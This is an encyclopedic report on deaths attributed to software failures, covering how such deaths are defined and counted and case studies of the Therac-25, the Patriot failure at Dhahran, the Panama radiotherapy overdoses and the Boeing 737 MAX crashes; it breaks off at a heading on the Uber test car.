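# Deaths caused by software failures, and how safety-critical industries learn from incidents

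## What counts as a death caused by software

Computer programs set radiation doses for radiotherapy, help fly airliners, control drug pumps and dispatch ambulances. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill, and since the late 1970s more and more of these systems have run on software. Some have failed, and people have died as a result. Nobody keeps an official count, and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, partly because they are based on different definitions of a death caused by software.

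The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) pointed out in *Everything You “Know” About Software and Safety is Probably Wrong* that a program is an abstraction and cannot blow up, burn or poison anyone. It hurts people only through a machine it controls, a person who acts on what the screen shows, or a service that stops when the program stops. Usually something other than the software could also have gone differently, since a physicist might have checked the dose or a pilot might have switched off the automation. Whether the software caused the death depends on how one judges the part these other factors played, and careful people disagree about that.

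### Defect, error and failure

In everyday speech, "bug" can mean a fault, an error or a failure. Dependability engineers, who study how far people can rely on a system, distinguish the three. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the moment when the service that users receive stops being correct. Faults in this sense include broken hardware and operators' mistakes. The narrower term "software defect" means a flaw in a program's code, design or specification that can make it behave dangerously.

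An invented example shows the difference between a defect, an error and a failure. A pump gives a patient a painkiller at the press of a button. The specification allows 40 milligrams in any 24 hours, and the program keeps a running total to enforce the limit. For simplicity, the programmer made the total reset to zero at midnight, which is the defect. One evening a patient takes 38 milligrams between six o'clock and midnight. The error occurs at midnight, when the stored total becomes 0 although it should be 38. If the patient sleeps until morning and then hardly uses the button, the error will harm nobody and go unnoticed. But the patient presses the button at ten past twelve, and the failure occurs when the pump delivers 5 milligrams that it should have withheld.

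Even then there may be no harm, since many patients would tolerate 43 milligrams. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never affect a system's external behavior, and that most of the defects left in large programs show up only under rare combinations of conditions. The midnight reset defect could be present in thousands of pumps for years and kill only one person.

### Four kinds of case

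The pump's programmer departed from the specification, but a small change to the story would make that untrue. If the specification itself had called for a reset at midnight, the code would be correct by the usual test, and the patient would still get the same 5 milligrams. Or the limit might work, but a tired nurse might set it on a screen where 4.0 and 40 look alike. The hospital might have loaded the adult limits onto the pumps in the children's ward, or the server that supplies the limits might be down, so that no pump will start.

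All four occur in practice. Most people picture code that departs from its specification, and the best-known example is the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s.

Deaths are harder to attribute to software when the code did what its specification required but the specification was dangerous. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a case from Afghanistan. A soldier entered a target's coordinates into a GPS receiver, saw the low-battery light, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also involved software that met a dangerous specification. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that many, perhaps most, software-related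 accidents are of this kind. They give no count, so this is a judgement based on decades of work in the field.

A display or workflow can also lead to use error, a mistake made while using a system, whether the user or the design was to blame. Investigators have attributed several air crashes to "mode confusion", in which the automation worked as designed but not as the pilots expected. In October 2005, an Airbus A319 flying from Heathrow to Budapest lost cockpit power, including the radio the pilot needed for a Mayday call. According to the National Research Council, the crew had a way to restore power, but it was too far down a list to appear on the screen unless they cleared the items above it by hand.

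Finally, the software may be absent or wrongly set up. The committee thought that the 1997 crash of a Korean Air 747 on Guam would almost certainly not have happened if technicians had correctly configured a system that warns of aircraft flying too low. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) separates safety from reliability with the example of a car that often fails to start, which is unreliable but safe. That distinction does not hold in cases where safety depends on the software working. An ambulance dispatch system that often fails to start is both unreliable and unsafe.

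These kinds overlap. The GPS receiver had a dangerous specification, and it also made it easy for a hurried user to make a mistake. Not everyone agrees that all four involve a software failure. Thomas defines failure as the inability to perform an intended function "as designed", so by that definition a pump whose designers specified the midnight reset has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a service also fails when its specification described that purpose badly. The wider definition is better for counting deaths, because the patient gets the same overdose either way. Under it, a software failure is any event in which software does something harmful, or does not deliver a service people depend on, whether or not it met its specification. The drawback is that failures become, as Avižienis and colleagues admit, "subjective and disputable", and people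 sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

Deliberate attacks are a separate subject, even though attackers typically exploit ordinary flaws in programs. A flaw causes an accident when circumstances happen to line up, whereas an attacker looks for those circumstances. The number of deaths from attacks therefore depends on the attackers' motives as well as on the program, and the record of past accidents is a poor guide to it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew a similar line in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which collected computer-related deaths up to the end of 1992. He excluded deaths from weapons that killed as intended, but included those that followed when a defensive missile system failed to stop an incoming missile. Any such line leaves some cases hard to classify. In the summer of 2005, computer viruses put radiotherapy machines in Merseyside and Boston out of action, and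 a virus that spreads by itself can do this even if its author never had hospitals in mind.

### The "but for" test

Even if everyone agrees that the software failed, the failure may not have caused the death. Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the death would have happened but for the failure. The US Supreme Court explained what this test requires in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin from a dealer named Burrage. The experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin, only that his death would have been much less likely. The justices held that this was not enough to find that the death "resulted from" the heroin.

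A but-for cause need not be the only cause. If someone poisons a man already weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it. The Court also gave an example from baseball. When a team wins 1 to 0, the victory results from the one home run, even though it also took good pitching. When the team wins 5 to 2, nobody would say the victory results from a home run in the first inning.

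Very few deaths would count as caused by software if it had to be the sole cause. The National Research Council wrote in 2007 that accidents usually have several causes and that "software is rarely the sole cause". The committee did not find this reassuring, since software ought to reduce the risk of failure. MacKenzie had earlier found that flaws in the technology alone had seldom caused the deaths he studied. He therefore required only that the computer be causally important to a death, and he included cases where the equipment worked but people misread it or trusted it too much.

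Thomas gives the example of a driver on the way to a meeting who takes a corner too fast, skids on a patch of oil and hits a road sign. If the speed, the oil or the sign had been absent, there would have been no collision, so each is a but-for cause, though none was sufficient by itself. Investigators call such things contributing factors, meaning conditions that made an accident more likely, or worse, without being sufficient for it. The term is broader than the but-for test because it also covers conditions that only raised the odds. The Supreme Court objected that a contributing-cause rule, taken literally, would include every factor that made any contribution, however small. The justices saw no way to tell whether a drug would count if it made death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5.

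The but-for test has a gap when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. If a bedside monitor's alarm software has crashed and its loudspeaker wire has also come loose, fixing only one fault would not restore the sound, so on a literal reading neither fault caused the silence. The justices knew of this problem, which they illustrated with a man stabbed and shot at the same moment, but left it open because they did not need to resolve it to decide the case.

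A court deciding on a mandatory 20-year sentence has good reason to be strict about what counts as a cause. Accident investigators want to prevent the next accident, and a 2010 European Union regulation on air accidents has them look for causes "and/or contributing factors". A count of deaths serves neither purpose exactly, so whoever makes one has to choose how strictly to define a cause.

### Named and statistical deaths

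Another invented case shows how much the choice matters. A defective update takes down a hospital's electronic prescribing system for a night, and the ward has run out of the paper forms it keeps as a backup. An 81-year-old woman with a blood infection and a weak heart waits five hours for an antibiotic she should have received within one. She dies two days later. Her doctors estimate that 30 percent of patients like her die when treated promptly and 45 percent die after a delay this long.

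A strict definition might require that the code departed from its specification and that the patient would probably have lived without the failure. The update meets the first requirement, but her death doesn't meet the second. Of every 45 such patients who die after a delay, 30 would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay made the difference for her is one in three. Her death does count under a loose definition, which requires only that the failure contributed, because the outage made her death "50 percent more likely". (The Supreme Court left open whether an increase of that size is enough.) The missing forms also contributed. When a pharmacy database failed for most of a day at an actual hospital in the Chicago area, staff rebuilt the medication records from paper at the nurses' stations, and no patient was harmed.

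If the same outage hits a whole region and delays treatment for 100 such patients, about 45 die instead of 30. The outage has therefore caused about 15 deaths, assuming that the delay saved nobody. But the strict definition, applied to one patient at a time, gives a count of zero, and the loose one gives 45.

The fifteen are statistical deaths, meaning a rise in mortality with no identifiable victims, whereas a named death is that of an identifiable person. Both are attributable deaths, which would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the failure. Some of the other thirty may also be attributable, because those patients may have died days sooner than they otherwise would have, which a monthly mortality figure would not show. Even the fifteen would be hard to notice within a single ward. In a ward with six such patients, about two deaths would be expected among those admitted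 on a normal night and about three after the outage, a difference no one would think odd.

MacKenzie encountered both sorts of death. Between 1982 and 1991, a hospital in North Staffordshire gave cancer patients too little radiation because it used a computerised system incorrectly. Many of them died, but doctors could not tell which would have survived on the full dose. MacKenzie included these deaths, though the best available figure was "tens" rather than hundreds. He left out patients who died in London in 1992 while a new ambulance dispatch system was failing, because the coroners seemed to think that faster ambulances would not have saved them. The coroners may have been right, but if they meant "probably would not have", they could have been right about each patient even if the failure caused some of the deaths, as with the fifteen.

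Governments treat statistical deaths as real. Thomas explains that British officials use the value of a statistical life when they decide which road improvements to pay for. This value is the amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together add up to one fewer death.

### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Most software failures that could kill people do not. Safety engineers call an event an accident if it kills or seriously injures people or causes major damage. An incident is any event that harmed someone or could have, so every accident is also an incident. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm.

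Aviation officials use "incident" more narrowly. *Definitions Aviation*, the glossary of the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB), defines it as an occurrence "other than an accident" that affects or could affect safety. Between incidents and accidents is a middle category, the serious incident, which the European Union defines by a high probability of an accident. The STSB's *Definition of a serious incident* lists a fuel shortage and two aircraft converging unintentionally among its typical examples. From here on, this report uses "incident" in the wide sense, except in the phrase "serious incident".

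Deaths are a small part of the harm. MacKenzie cites a set of British accidents involving computer-controlled industrial machinery, in which there were 14 major injuries and 40 minor ones for each death. He expected fewer injuries per death in air travel, where crashes tend to be fatal.

On September 14, 2004, a countdown timer in the software at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, reached zero and shut the system down. Controllers lost voice contact with every aircraft above 13,000 feet across a wide area of southern California and neighbouring states. The National Research Council called this perhaps the most serious software-related near miss up to 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, knew about the defect. It was sending out a patch and had told staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they had not done so. The backup came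 on and failed within a minute. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times, and according to the *New York Times*, only onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented collisions. If two aircraft had collided, the event would have been an accident rather than a near miss, even though the software and maintenance failures were the same.

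## Deaths traced to errors in the code

The timer at Palmdale killed nobody, but two other small programming mistakes, one in a radiotherapy machine and one in a missile battery, are the standard examples of code that did. Neither is typical, since most software-related accidents seem to come from dangerous specifications, as Leveson (2017) also noted in *The Therac-25*. A death ought to be easiest to attribute to software when someone can point to the faulty lines, but even these two cases differ in how clearly the deaths can be attributed to the code.

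### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that treats tumours with a beam of fast electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had it ready for sale in late 1982, and eleven clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. For tumours near the surface, the machine used the electrons directly. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the X rays also absorbed most of them.

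A rotating turntable moved magnets into the beam's path to spread it for electron treatment, or the target and the filter for X rays. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used with an ordinary light to line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The danger in any such machine is that the beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with hardware interlocks, devices that keep the beam off unless everything is in position. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had them, but the company left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Leveson noted in *Medical Devices* (1995) that no official body had investigated the accidents as a whole, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which she and Turner, both academics, pieced together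 from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They found that one person had written the software over several years, building on code for an older machine. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

Six overdoses are known. A normal single dose was about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

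| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November 1985 |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
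| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 in later tests | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April 1987; already had terminal cancer |

The woman in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician he had burned her. He replied that this was impossible. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run the electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. AECL did not investigate, even after the patient sued in November.

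At Hamilton, seven weeks after the first overdose, the machine stopped five times with the display reading "no dose". After each of the first four stops, the operator pressed "P" for "proceed", which was normal practice. The software treated many faults as a "pause" that a single key could clear, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. AECL could not reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position, and claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, that it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant to the clinic and the Canadian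 radiation authorities both wanted a position sensor that did not depend on the computer, but AECL did not fit one. Leveson and Turner think the switch was probably not the cause and that a software error caused this overdose too, since it closely resembled a later one at Yakima.

The next case was at Yakima, where a patient developed a burn in parallel stripes. The staff wrote to AECL, which answered that no malfunction or operator error could have produced the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had been dealing with the Hamilton overdose for months. The staff even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did not, and the hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later explained that after such a large claimed improvement in safety, nobody there had believed the accelerator could be at fault.

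The fault came to light in Tyler. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X ray out of habit when she wanted "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen, which showed "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. The reading was low because the radiation had been so intense that it swamped the instruments measuring it. The only explanation available to her was "dose input 2", which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. She pressed "P" to resume treatment. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table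 to find help.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the message. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the building had an electrical problem. An independent firm found no such problem, and the clinic resumed treatment on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and went through her keystrokes with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 by editing quickly. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. He succeeded only after Hager explained how fast he needed to type.

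What they had found was a race condition, a defect in which the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from AECL's description:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that the operator had finished entering the prescription.
2. A setup task looked up the beam settings for the mode she had typed, which was X ray, and began to adjust a set of magnets. This took about 8 seconds.
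3. The task was meant to watch for edits during those 8 seconds. But it looked for them only while a certain flag was on, and a delay routine, which ran several times, switched the flag off at the end of its first run. The task missed any edit after that.
4. Meanwhile a separate task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The screen then showed the right prescription and the turntable was set for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X rays. The program apparently did not check that these agreed. The overdose occurred only if the operator completed the correction within 8 seconds, so the danger grew as staff typed faster.

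A different defect caused the overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte variable was not zero. A setup routine ran several hundred times while the machine was being prepared, adding 1 to the variable on each pass to keep it above zero. But one byte cannot hold a number higher than 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of these moments, with the turntable still in the mirror position. The beam came on at full energy with neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in its path. AECL corrected the defect by making the routine store a fixed number instead of counting.

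Correcting the whole machine took much longer. After the second Tyler overdose, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, declared the machine defective on May 2, 1986, and demanded a corrective action plan. The agency found the first versions too vague, and AECL was still revising the plan when the January overdose happened. According to the company's quality assurance manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them. In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise its customers to stop routine treatments, and the advice remained in effect until August.

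The fifth and final plan, from July 1987, repaired both defects and made 23 other changes to the software. It also added protections that worked independently of the software: a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a sensor that gave operators a separate reading of the turntable's position, and an interlock that ensured the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Operators now had to re-enter the whole prescription after any fault in the dose measurement.

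Sources disagree about how many of the six patients the machine killed, but the evidence supports three deaths. Leveson and Turner describe three deaths from the overdoses, those of the two men in Tyler and the second Yakima patient. The overdoses clearly caused the Tyler deaths. One of those patients had skin cancer on his face, and an autopsy found acute radiation injury to his brain. The Yakima patient was already dying, so his death can be attributed to the overdose only if it hastened his death, as his family alleged in a lawsuit that was settled. The National Research Council cited Leveson and Turner for "more than five deaths", which must be a mistake because all six patients would have to have died of the overdoses. The first Yakima patient was alive when Leveson and Turner wrote, and the autopsy on the Hamilton patient gave cancer as the cause of death.

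The evidence about what caused these deaths is also unusually good, because the Therac-20 contained the defect behind the Tyler overdoses. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students started practising on it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the same defect. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so only the fuses were damaged. The Tyler deaths therefore required both the defect and the lack of protective circuits, and each passes the "but for" test. Leveson and Turner criticised earlier accounts for blaming only a software error. They wrote that "there is always another software bug", and the Yakima accident involved a different one.

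### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles, which are designed to shoot down aircraft and other missiles, was guarding the air base there but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

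The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, it faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour, and the batteries generally stayed in one place. When the radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from the airspace around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the target and did not fire.

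The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with the digits 0011 repeating forever. The computer worked with 24 bits at a time, so it cut the number short. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the stored value as 0.00011001100110011001100, which is too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error grows to about 0.34 seconds.

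GAO published a table of the timing error after different running times. The last column below shows how far a Scud travels in a time equal to the error, at GAO's figure of 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second).

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate, GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
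| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The times agree with the calculation to the last digit, but the distances differ because GAO's imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which GAO did not explain. The conclusion does not depend on the speed. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent of the range gate after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to the running time. It would therefore reach 50 percent after 20 hours, the point at which, according to Army officials, the system could no longer track a Scud. After 100 hours it would be 250 percent.

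But the rounding error cannot be the whole explanation, as Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are a third of a second slow, the errors cancel when the program subtracts one from the other. Skeel learned that the Army had modified the software several times to cope with fast missiles. One change was a more accurate way of converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not added it to all of them.

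The defect that mattered at Dhahran was an incomplete repair to the code that converted times. The old conversion was imprecise, but its errors nearly cancelled when the program used it for both ends of an interval. Suppose that two pulses are exactly one second apart and the system has been running for 100 hours. If the program converts both times the old way, it gets an interval of 0.999999 seconds, which is accurate enough. If it converts the first time the old way and the second the new way, it gets 1.3433 seconds and looks for the Scud hundreds of metres from its actual position.

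The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli measurements on February 11, confirmed them, and released corrected software on February 16. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a stretch, and they did not use the data to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking Scuds altogether. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a restart earlier on the day of the attack would have been enough to avoid the tracking failure. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because the Army had needed time to arrange transport in a war zone.

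### Would a working Patriot have saved the soldiers?

GAO's findings leave little doubt that the software kept the battery from engaging the Scud. The 28 soldiers might have died even if the battery had fired, because a Patriot could have missed. The Army's estimate of the Patriot's success rate in the Gulf War fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992.

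Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, thought even the lowest of these was far too high. He said so to a House committee in April 1992, in a statement titled *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*. He and his colleague George Lewis then studied news footage of Patriots trying to intercept Scuds. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) reported many misses, a few hits that failed to destroy the warhead, and no unambiguous case of a Patriot destroying one.

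Robert Stein of Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, and two co-authors argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis had defined success in a way that virtually guaranteed a finding of total failure. This objection has some merit in the case of Dhahran, where a Patriot could have saved the soldiers by knocking the warhead off course without destroying it. The Army counted some engagements as successes because the Patriot had deflected the warhead or weakened its explosion.

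A panel of physicists set up by the American Physical Society reviewed the dispute. Its report, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), found the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting". The panel also doubted that Patriots had deflected Scuds, because a few of the warhead's 50-gram pellets would hardly push a falling Scud aside unless they changed the way it flew. It noted that Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff had both said that Patriots intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. But the panel did not score the engagements itself. The Army's studies were classified, and American crews had not routinely used data recorders, apparently for fear of making the system malfunction.

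Even if the Patriot had hit the Scud, it might not have saved everyone. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes a reputed success over Riyadh in which a Patriot broke a Scud into several large pieces. One struck an office building, killing one person and injuring scores.

If a successful engagement would have saved all 28 soldiers, a rough estimate of the deaths caused by the software failure depends on the Patriot's disputed success rate. At the Army's figure of 59 percent, the failure caused between 16 and 17 expected deaths, and each soldier would probably have lived without it. Patriots engaged about 16 Scuds over Israel, so one interception there would be a success rate of about 6 percent. At that rate, the failure caused fewer than two expected deaths, and each soldier would probably have died anyway. The critics have the better evidence, because the Army lowered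 its own figure twice and the physicists' panel largely upheld the video analysis. Lists of deaths caused by software that include all 28 soldiers are right only if the Patriot would certainly have stopped the Scud, which is more than the Army claimed even in March 1991. The two deaths in Tyler do not raise this doubt, because both men would have received an ordinary dose if the machine had worked.

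## Deaths where the software ran as designed

The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019, and in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, followed its specification, which relied on a pilot or driver to step in within seconds. It had no coding errors like those AECL's engineers could find and repair in the Therac-25's program after the overdoses at Tyler. A series of overdoses at a cancer hospital in Panama is a borderline case, because the program gave a wrong answer, but only when staff entered data in a way the manual did not describe.

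### Panama, 2000 to 2001

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated cancers of the pelvis with gamma rays from a cobalt source. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a program made by the American company Multidata calculated how long the beam should stay on. A physicist entered each block by tracing its outline, and the program accepted no more than four blocks per beam. One oncologist wanted five for some patients. The physicists at first left the smallest block out of the calculation, which gave those patients a few percent less radiation than prescribed.

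In August 2000 they found that the program would accept several blocks traced as if they were one. A team of experts later reconstructed the method for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes their tests. The physicist traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop and the outer edges in a second. The treatment time was roughly right if the loops ran in opposite directions, but if they ran in the same direction, the program calculated only half the true dose at a depth of 10 centimetres and doubled the treatment time to compensate. The same thing happened when the team traced a single small block in one corner with a double loop. The program gave no warning, and the diagram on the screen showed the blocks in their correct places.

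Several checks missed the error. Two people checked every chart for copying mistakes, but nobody recalculated the computer's treatment times by hand. In November 2000, oncologists saw unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the charts, but the physicists found nothing wrong. Auditors tested the program in February 2001 with a single block and found the dose accurate to within 2.1 percent. They did not know about the new method because staff had never written it down. The hospital was treating 70 to 80 patients a day on one machine, many of them in the evening with only a technician present. The physicists discovered the error in March 2001.

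They identified 28 overexposed patients. Cari Borrás, a physicist who investigated for the Pan American Health Organization, followed the group for four more years. The later figures in this table come from Borrás's 2006 paper, *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*.

| Date of count | Deaths among the 28 | Deaths attributed to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 (IAEA) | 8 | At least 5, probably |
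| May 2002 | 17 | 13 |
| June 2004 | 21 | 17 |
| August 2005 | 23 | At least 18 |

All of these patients had cancer, and some would have died of it anyway. The evidence that radiation caused deaths is still convincing, because the risk of death rose with the dose. Deaths began at rectal doses equivalent to 70 to 80 gray (a gray is 100 rads) in ordinary daily fractions, and every patient whose equivalent dose exceeded 130 gray died.

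The number of overexposed patients is uncertain. Borrás did not know what criterion the institute's physicists had used to pick the 28. She found another 28 whose blocks the physicists had also entered as one outline, but with the loops in opposite directions, and these patients had received 6 percent too much radiation on average. One man on the original list had received 93 gray instead of 65, but the IAEA team thought he had received too little because he had stopped treatment at the institute after six sessions. He had continued at a private clinic, where a physicist who also worked at the institute converted the wrong treatment time to suit the clinic's machine.

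Three of the institute's physicists went on trial in May 2004, and the prosecutor sought second-degree murder convictions. In November the court convicted two of them of involuntary manslaughter and acquitted the third, according to the trade magazine Baseline. The two received four years in prison and a seven-year ban from their profession. A judge later replaced the prison terms with fines of $7,300 each, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *The low cost of lives*. The newspaper also reports that the third physicist was convicted and fined $14,600, which conflicts with Baseline's account. Prosecutors charged neither the institute nor its oncologists. Plaintiffs from Panama sued Multidata in both Missouri and Panama. The Missouri court held that the case belonged in Panama, and the Panamanian court dismissed it because the plaintiffs had filed in two places at once.

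### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had given it larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

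The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again, and it could keep doing so as long as the sensor was wrong.

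Boeing considered this acceptable because it expected pilots to recognize a familiar problem, a stabilizer moving when it should not, and to cut power to its motor with two switches on the centre console. Its analysis allowed them about four seconds to respond. In one of Boeing's simulator sessions, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. A faulty sensor also set off other alarms, including airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column, and Boeing had not tested how crews would react to all of them at once. The House of Representatives' transport committee later found Boeing's assumptions about pilots' response times faulty, Business Jet Traveler reported.

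On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia had this fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. A different crew flew the same plane the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, and the plane dived into the Java Sea. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the plane had been in the air for 13 minutes, and all 189 people on board died.

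Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots within ten days. An emergency directive of November 7 required airlines to add a warning to the flight manual that a false sensor reading could cause the nose to pitch down repeatedly, and to instruct crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS, though Boeing described the function to airlines a few days later.

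In December, FAA staff estimated that without a software change there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 coped with a false activation. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing revised MCAS, because it judged that the directive made the risk acceptable in the meantime. Most of the 15 crashes were expected much later, when thousands of the planes would be in service. Fewer than 400 were flying that winter, so a second crash within months was very unlikely by the FAA's figures.

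The second crash happened on March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first. An angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the directive required. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but the plane's high speed put so much air pressure on the tail that the wheel was too hard to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from both crashes to 346.

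Other countries' regulators grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on March 13. The FAA let the plane return in November 2020 with a revised MCAS that compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked to avoid when it sold the original plane.

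### The Uber test car in Tempe

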